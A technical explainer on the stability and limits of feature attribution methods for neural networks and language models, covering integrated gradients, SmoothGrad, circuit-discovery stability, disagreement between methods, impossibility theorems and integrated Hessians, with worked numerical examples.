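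An unchanged prediction is not enough to show that an attribution should have stayed the same, because a faithful attribution has to change when the model's reasoning changes. For example, let $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0). At (1.01, 1), integrated gradients gives scores of 1.01 and 0, because $x_1$ is larger along the whole path. At (1, 1.01), it gives 0 and 1.01. The inputs have barely changed and the output is the same, but the scores should swap because the function now returns $x_2$ instead of $x_1$.

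### Small changes to the input

Captum measures stability with a function called sensitivity. If $A(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$, then by default

$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_{k=1,\ldots,10}\frac{\lVert A(x+\delta_k) - A(x)\rVert}{\lVert A(x)\rVert},$$

where each $\delta_k$ adds a random number between −0.02 and 0.02 to every coordinate of the input. If the scores are 3 and 4 and the worst of the ten perturbations changes them to 3 and 5, sensitivity is $1/5 = 0.2$. Yeh and colleagues' original measure is the largest change itself. Dividing by the size of the original scores stops a method from looking unstable just because its scores are large.

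This measure suits images better than text. For text, the user has to pass embeddings, so it measures how the scores vary near a word's embedding rather than how they respond to a synonym. A change of 0.02 is tiny for a pixel value between 0 and 1 but large for an embedding whose coordinates are a few hundredths. Ten random draws can easily miss the worst direction among thousands of coordinates, and the function does not check whether the prediction changed. Users can supply their own perturbations, such as swapping in near-synonyms, which would be more informative for a language model.

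Rewording a whole prompt is a more realistic test, but it changes the number and order of the tokens, so there is no obvious way to match token scores between wordings. Internal units are easier to compare because they are the same for every wording. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and in the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 1B, then repeated the search with paraphrased prompts. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number found in either. Two circuits of ten edges each that share eight have an index of $8/12 = 0.67$.

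They paraphrased prompts for two tasks, indirect object identification and Greater-Than, in which the model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt. Across five combinations of model and task, the Jaccard index averaged 0.80 (range 0.64 to 0.89). Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.80 share about 89% of their edges, so rewording left most of each circuit in place. This result is about connections between components and doesn't show how much token scores would change.

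### What averaging over noise repairs and blurs

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed a simple way to make gradients steadier. They add random noise to the input several times and average the results:

$$\hat A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} A(x + \epsilon_k),$$

where each $\epsilon_k$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. They had noticed that a pixel's gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical and that the network classifies correctly.

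Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input reduces the effect of small, rapid fluctuations in a function. For example, $f = x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, but its gradient swings between 0 and 2. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.01$ and enough draws, the average gradient is close to 1, which describes the function much better than the gradient at a single point usually does.

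Averaging gradients over noisy inputs makes them more stable but can hide which input determines the output. For example, the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has gradients of 1 and 0 at (1.01, 1). Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ makes $x_2$ the larger input in 47% of draws, so the smoothed gradients are 0.53 and 0.47, and swapping the two input values hardly changes them. Averaging also does not correct errors that are the same at every neighbouring point. If an attention weight is saturated throughout the region that the noise covers, its smoothed gradient is still close to zero.

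Yeh and colleagues prove that a smoothed explanation is always at least as stable as the average of its neighbours. Smoothing also makes the explanation more faithful if the model responds in much the same way at neighbouring inputs and the errors in the explanations at those inputs differ in sign and cancel. In their tests on images, the gain in faithfulness varied greatly. For the plain gradient on handwritten digits, smoothing cut sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For integrated gradients on ImageNet photographs, it cut sensitivity from 0.93 to 0.48 but infidelity only from 0.24 to 0.23. However, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites work in which smoothing explanations by averaging them over a region drastically reduced their faithfulness.

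Captum calls this averaging noise tunnel and supports it for any of its attribution methods. The user can choose the mean of the noisy scores, the mean of their squares, or their variance. A token that scores 2 in every draw gets 2, 4 and 0 respectively, while a token that scores 3 in half the draws and −3 in the other half gets 0, 9 and 9. Ranking by variance would put a token with a large, steady score at the bottom.

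The default settings also need checking. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest pictures with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 draws. Captum defaults to five draws with a standard deviation of 1. That equals the full range of an image with pixels from 0 to 1, and could completely obscure a word's embedding. The text example for Interpreto, another attribution library, uses 50 draws and a noise level of 0.01. Combining 50 draws with 50-step integrated gradients takes 2,500 gradient evaluations.

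*Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) may contain an example of blurring in a language model. With integrated gradients, the attributions for Llama 3.2 1B showed an oscillating pattern. With SmoothGrad, the pattern disappeared and all the models behaved similarly. SmoothGrad may have removed an artefact or hidden a real difference between the models, and comparing the two methods cannot show which it did.

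### Retraining with another seed

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed usually produce models that make similar predictions. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested whether the attributions are similar too. They used BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each, with four datasets of headlines, film reviews and biographies. Each pair of models started from the same pretrained encoder but had different random values in the layers above it. For texts on which both models predicted the same label, they took the top 25% of tokens from each and calculated the Jaccard index. They also compared each trained model with a copy whose upper layers they had randomised. These are averages over the 16 combinations of model and dataset:

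| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and randomised copy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Random lists would overlap by about 14%. For integrated gradients, an overlap of 56% means the two models shared roughly 72% of their top tokens, but the figure ranged from 35% to 82%. The second column is more worrying because, with all three gradient methods, randomising the upper layers changed the top tokens about as much as retraining did. Some of that overlap is expected, though, because the randomised copy kept the trained model's encoder.

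Zafar and colleagues present the seed test as a check of implementation invariance. That axiom applies only to networks with equal outputs for every input, a far stronger condition than predicting the same label on the test texts. They note that a review often contains several words that indicate the same label. If one model relies on "superb" and the other on "wonderful", their attributions should differ. Removing each word from both models' inputs would test whether they rely on different words.

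The test covered only small classifiers with a shared encoder. Two language models pretrained separately from scratch have less in common, so their attributions could differ more.

### Baselines, steps and other settings

The number of integration steps should not affect the attributions, so any change it causes is numerical error. In the earlier tests, using too few steps could change which word in a text scored highest or produce a worse circuit. Changing the baseline changes what the input is compared with, so scores that differ between baselines are not necessarily unstable.

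Circuit searches have even more settings. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of a search on the chat model of Llama 3.2 1B. They varied the scoring method, how scores were combined across prompts (sum or median), and how edges outside the circuit were ablated. The table shows five of the resulting circuits for the Greater-Than task. The last column is calculated from the circuit sizes and the published Jaccard indices.

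| Scoring, aggregation, ablation | Edges | Prompts where circuit and model disagree | Edges shared with first circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs, sum, mean | 28 | 19% | 28 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, sum, patching | 16 | 20% | 16 |
| EAP, sum, patching | 23 | 20% | 15 |
| EAP-IG-activations, sum, patching | 17 | 20% | 4 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, median, patching | 10 | 20% | 3 |

The first two circuits have a Jaccard index of only 0.57, although the second lies entirely inside the first. Taking the median or switching to EAP-IG-activations replaced most of the edges. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the variants isolate different artefacts of noisy scores. Another possible reason is that circuits this small had almost no effect on the output, so the choice of edges hardly mattered. All the circuits tested with patching had the same error and the same Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full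 model, to the precision reported.

### The sample of prompts

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to test how much a circuit depends on the particular prompts used to score it. They drew 100 new datasets from the original with replacement, so that each repeated some prompts and omitted others, and ran the whole search on each. Across the five model-task combinations that they also tested with paraphrases, the average Jaccard index was 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.80 for paraphrasing.

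Leaving out some prompts is unlikely to change a circuit more than rewording them all, and the circuits' errors suggest that the runs were not comparable. On indirect object identification, Llama 3.2 1B's bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, while the circuits from paraphrased prompts disagreed on 16%. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a gap, so something else probably differed, such as the number of prompts. The low overlap is therefore partly due to circuits that do not reproduce the full model's behavior.

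They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of their eight combinations, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small passed. Its circuit, which had a single edge, scored 1.00.

They also traced the variation back to individual prompts. In GPT-2 small, they measured the exact effect of patching each edge. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean, and for EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean. They call the signal for any given edge weak, but averaging over many prompts makes it more reliable. With 100 independent prompts, the uncertainty in the average is a tenth of the standard deviation, or about 5% of the mean for exact patching and 10% or more for EAP. Variation between prompts is also not necessarily error, since an edge can matter more on some prompts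 than on others.

Averaging cannot fix the instability caused by the cutoff. If many edges have nearly equal scores, a small change in the sample determines which of them enter the circuit. In a further experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied the data and settings together and collected 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. Of 32,491 possible edges, only 464 ever appeared in a circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. The most common edge, from a late MLP block to the output, appeared in 91.5%. Because a core of edges is fairly stable while the others vary, a list of how often each edge appears is more useful than any single circuit.

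### When methods disagree

Different methods can also give different attributions for the same model, input and output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had often run into this. Nearly all considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable, but they expected the methods to agree on the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. Suppose one method gives "not", "good", "film" and "a" scores of −5, 4, 2 and 1, and another gives them 3, 6, 1 and 0.5. With the top three tokens by size, the measures are:

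| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top tokens on both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share on both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share on both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over all four tokens | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs in the same order | 5/6 |

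The same two attributions can agree perfectly or poorly, depending on the measure. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on news articles, using an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1. This is low, but random rankings of texts of about 44 words would score about 0.02.

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, on an LSTM and on DistilBERT, a compact version of the transformer BERT. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of token pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.43 on the LSTM and only 0.11 on DistilBERT. A tau of 0.11 means that two methods order about 55% of pairs the same way.

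Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For the linear model $f = 2x_1 + 0.1x_2$ in the first section, the gradient and gradient times input rank the two inputs in opposite orders because they correctly measure different quantities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only between methods with the same baseline, path, perturbations and way of valuing missing features. Neely and colleagues add that a text can have many equally good rankings of its words. For example, if two words contradict each other, there may be no answer to which matters more. They therefore reject judging a new method by its agreement with older ones.

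But some disagreement does come from error. Neely and colleagues left comparisons between integrated gradients and GradientSHAP out of their averages because the methods are so similar. With one baseline and no added noise, both estimate the same integral. The tau between the two methods averaged 0.82 on the LSTM but only 0.48 on DistilBERT, and sampling error is the most likely reason for much of that gap. Different definitions also don't justify disagreement when people use the methods for the same purpose. Someone who wants to know which word to remove to change an answer needs the method that identifies that word.

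*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree on them. This could produce a simpler model on which the methods agree for good reason, but it would not show which explanation of the original model was right. Zafar and colleagues also cite several works in which researchers deliberately trained models so that their attributions would be misleading.

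*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used integrated gradients, another gradient-based method and SHAP to score 116 SAE features for their role in classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Rank correlations between the three methods' scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The trained classifier's weights had almost no correlation with any of the three sets of scores.

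Interventions can sometimes show which method works better for a given purpose. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 cases in which a language model made a mistake, and masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model's top prediction changed. This took an average of 3.7 tokens with the plain gradient and 1.7 with the better of two LRP methods. Both LRP methods succeeded in every case, while the gradient failed in two. The result favours LRP for finding a few decisive tokens to mask, but not necessarily for other purposes.

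Researchers can also check whether their conclusion holds across attribution methods, even if individual scores change. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* repeated its main comparison with integrated gradients, gradient times input and SmoothGrad. It compared the words that matter most when a model predicts the next word with those that matter most when the model's activations predict a reader's brain activity. With all three methods, the top few per cent of words for the two tasks hardly overlapped.

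## What complete and linear attributions cannot tell

Exact and perfectly stable scores may still not be enough to answer a question about the model. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that for some common questions, any complete and linear method, such as integrated gradients or SHAP, can do no better than random guessing.

### Two functions with the same score

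Suppose two models each take one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first computes $F_1(x) = x$. The second computes $F_2(x)$, which rises linearly from 0 to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls linearly to 1 at $x = 1$. The slope of $F_2$ is about 1.22 over the first nine-tenths of the path and −1 over the last tenth, which averages to 1. Integrated gradients therefore gives the input a score of 1 in both models.

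When the input increases to 1.05, $F_1$ rises to 1.05, while $F_2$ falls to 0.95 if its slope stays the same. The score does not show whether the output will rise or fall.

The score does correctly predict the effect of setting the input back to 0, which lowers either function by 1. Researchers often zero high-scoring neurons in one experiment and double them in the next. For a neuron with either of these curves, the score predicts the result of the first experiment but not the second.

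### The premises and the proof

The theorem has three premises:

- The class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not restrict its behaviour further away. The preprint, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), notes that neural networks easily satisfy this.
- The method is complete and linear. Linear has a narrow meaning here: if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.
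- The question is about what happens when a feature changes within some range around its actual value, and the baseline lies outside that range.

A result in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) makes the proof easy to follow. If a model depends on only one feature, completeness and sensitivity(b) force that feature's score to equal the whole change in output, $f(x_j) - f(x_j')$. The score therefore depends only on the function's values at the input and the baseline. Two models can behave in any two ways near the input, such as one rising and the other falling, and still have identical scores, because each function can be bent on the way to the baseline so that both have the same total change. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up functions of many features.

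Any rule for interpreting the scores has to treat these two models alike. If it answers "rising" with probability $q$, it is right with probability $q$ for one model and $1 - q$ for the other. Hence

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

where sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of a correct "yes" across all models for which "yes" is right, and specificity is the same for "no". Tossing a coin without looking at the model gives a sum of exactly 1.

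The theorem describes what the scores leave undetermined in the worst case over a whole class of models, so someone who knows more about a particular model may be able to do better. Completeness and linearity do not conflict, and integrated gradients satisfies both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* misstates the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

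### How irregular trained language models are

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They moved the activation after the first layer in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. For similar prompts, such as a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the smallest model's output changed at a nearly steady rate. For dissimilar prompts, it hardly changed near either end of the line and jumped in between. There was typically one jump, although hundreds or thousands of MLP units changed sign along the way.

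Trained models are therefore much more regular than the theorem allows, but this regularity does not make the scores more informative about small changes. The curve $\sigma(20(x - 0.5))$ has the same shape, with a steep rise between two flat stretches. It rises by 0.9999 between 0 and 1, which is the score, but its slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.0009. Someone who knows that models have such plateaus can predict that a small change will have almost no effect, but the score does not improve that prediction.

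Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, Janiak and colleagues found sharper jumps in larger models and later in training. Untrained models responded almost linearly. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) found that simple linear approximations worked better for larger GPT-2 models, but those approximations describe small changes around a prompt's own activations. The two results are compatible because a model can become more linear near real prompts while the boundaries between them become sharper.

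The width of a plateau also depends on direction, which a score computed along a single path does not capture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early activations in six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and measured the effect near the last layer. Directions that represent a concept, such as wealth or gender, had a stronger effect than mixtures of two such directions. For wealth and gender in Gemma 2 9B, their fitted curve implies that an even mixture would have to go about 6% further than either direction alone to leave the plateau, if both directions were equally sensitive.

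### Smoothness and a nearby baseline

If the target bends little between the baseline and the input, its average slope has to be close to its slope at the input. For integrated gradients, the definition gives

$$\left|\mathrm{IG}_i - (x_i - x_i')\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)\right| \le \frac{M}{2}\,|x_i - x_i'|\,\lVert x - x'\rVert,$$

where $M$ is the largest curvature along the path (the norm of the matrix of second derivatives). When the right side is small, the score is close to gradient times input difference, which does describe small changes.

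Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a similar bound for a wider class of methods, but it grows with the number of features. It also requires that a small change in the model's outputs cause only a small change in the scores, and integrated gradients does not meet this condition. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000(x_1 - x_2))$ to a model changes its output by at most 0.01, but at the input (1, 1), with a zero baseline, it changes the two integrated gradients scores by 10 and −10. The Shapley value meets the condition because it uses only the model's outputs.

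A nearby baseline helps because, by the inequality above, the error shrinks faster than the score as the baseline approaches the input. With a baseline of 0.95, the scores are 0.05 for $F_1$ and −0.05 for $F_2$, and both signs are right. A baseline of 0.8 is still too far away, because it gives $F_2$ a score of 0.02, which has the wrong sign.

For text, there may be no token close enough to the original to use as a baseline. With a nearby baseline, the scores also explain only how the model distinguishes two nearly identical inputs, not why it predicted "Rome" rather than something unrelated. For hidden units, a nearby baseline is easy to choose, such as 95% of the actual activation, but the plain gradient then gives almost the same information with a single backward pass.

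### Whether a ranking escapes

Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to Matryoshka Attribution, which learns an ordering of units. Only the differences between its scores have meaning, so the scores cannot be complete. They are not linear either. When there is only one unit, its weight must equal the budget regardless of its score, so training never moves the score away from zero.

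This is correct, but a ranking does not by itself avoid the problem, because two models with identical integrated-gradients scores also have identical rankings. Giving up completeness is not enough either. Taimeskhanov and Garreau give it up in their framework, which builds scores from simple step functions. But in their introductory version, the score for a model with one input is the model's output, which is 1 for both $F_1$ and $F_2$.

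Matryoshka Attribution can distinguish the two functions, but not in a way that helps here. Suppose a model sums the contributions of thousands of units, one of which follows $F_2$ while the rest follow $F_1$. After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores rank these units by their average slope along the path, weighted by $6t(1-t)$. The weighted slope is 1 for $F_1$ and 1.16 for $F_2$, so the $F_2$ unit ranks first, even though it is the only unit that would lower the output if its activation increased.

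Arora and colleagues put more weight on a second argument, that their method optimises directly for a task the user has chosen. The ranking suits the task in their benchmark tests, but a user with a different question would need a different training objective.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies on the first of two near-duplicate features, and another run produces a model that relies on the second. A faithful ranking has to reverse the order of the two features between the models, which makes it unstable. This limit applies to comparisons between trained models, so it does not rule out a faithful ranking for one fixed model.

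### Testing the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task before choosing a method that addresses it directly. Their theorem covers three common tasks: describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding spurious features (those the model should not rely on) and finding a change that would reverse a decision (recourse). Their experiments covered eight datasets. They conclude that once the task is defined, running the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

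For $F_1$ and $F_2$, we can answer the question by running the model at 1 and 1.05. With many features, we can change them all at random within the chosen range and count how often the output rises. About 400 runs are enough to estimate that share to within five percentage points, however many features there are. Finding which individual features matter takes more runs, so scores remain useful for choosing which neurons to test.

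### AND, OR and the limits of single scores

One score per feature also cannot show how features work together, even for smooth, simple functions and questions about ablation. The table illustrates this with three logic gates, each written as a polynomial, with both inputs on and a baseline with both off. An AND gate is on only when both inputs are on, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is.

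| | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ | $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, each input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fall in output when one input is turned off | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated Hessians, each input alone | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Hessians, the pair | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Integrated gradients gives the same scores for AND and OR, although turning off one input switches off the AND gate and leaves the OR gate on. Any other method that satisfies completeness and symmetry must also give these scores, because the two inputs play identical roles and their scores must sum to 1. Ablating one input at a time distinguishes AND from OR, but it cannot distinguish an OR gate from two inputs that do nothing.

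### What integrated Hessians add

Statisticians have long split outcomes into main effects, which come from single features, and interaction effects, which come from groups of features. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applies this distinction to neural networks and includes integrated Hessians among the methods for measuring interactions between pairs of features.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced integrated Hessians. They observed that a feature's integrated-gradients score is itself a function of the input, so one can apply integrated gradients to it again. The result shows how much feature $j$ contributed to the score of feature $i$. For two different features it is

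$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

For the AND gate, the second derivative is 1 and the double integral is 1/4. Adding $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$ gives the 0.5 in the table. Subtracting 0.25 from an input's original score of 0.5 leaves its main effect, 0.25. All the entries add up to the change in output. The interaction is positive for the AND gate because its inputs reinforce each other, and negative for the OR gate because its inputs are partly redundant.

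The main effects need careful interpretation because each input of the AND gate gets 0.25, although neither changes the output on its own. Calculating the interaction directly from the four on-off combinations, as $F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0)$, gives 1 for AND and −1 for OR, twice the values in the table.

Janizek and colleagues tried the method on a DistilBERT model they had trained to classify film reviews. The model rated "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler convolutional network rated the sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, including that between "movie" and "bad". In another review, several negative adjectives had positive interactions with one another. This is the OR pattern, since each extra adjective adds less to an already negative rating. These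 are single examples, and the tests against known interactions used simulated data.

The impossibility theorem also applies to Integrated Hessians. With only one feature, there are no pairs, so the main effect equals the ordinary score. $F_1$ and $F_2$ therefore both still get a score of 1.

### What pairwise scores cost

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. A prompt of 20 tokens has 190 pairs, but the 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B have about 105 billion. Janizek and colleagues found their method slower than others for small numbers of features but more practical for 500 features. A sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, an older method from game theory, would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours to score all pairs of 500 features on 1,000 examples.

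The method also needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation when computing the scores, without retraining the model. Llama doesn't need this replacement because its activation function is already smooth.

The path is a further difficulty for language models. The double integral is equivalent to a single integral over $u = \alpha\beta$ with weight $-u\ln u$, which is largest about 37% of the way from the baseline to the input and falls to zero at the input. The interaction score therefore depends mostly on how the model responds to blends of the baseline and input embeddings, and hardly at all on its behaviour near the real text.

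Pairwise scores have the same problem with interactions among three or more inputs that single-input scores have with interactions between pairs. For a three-way AND gate, $x_1x_2x_3$, with all inputs on, every main effect and every pairwise score $\Gamma_{ij}$ is 1/9. The function $\tfrac{4}{9}(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)-\tfrac{1}{9}(x_1+x_2+x_3)$ has the same output and the same integrated Hessians. But turning off one input lowers the AND gate's output to 0 and the other function's output only to 2/9.

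Arora and colleagues note that a complete causal account of $n$ units requires testing every combination, which takes $2^n$ forward passes. For the 23 neurons in the earlier example about the capital of the state containing Dallas, that would be 8.4 million passes. Patching each neuron and each pair would take only 276, so researchers can measure pairwise interactions directly for a shortlist of that size.
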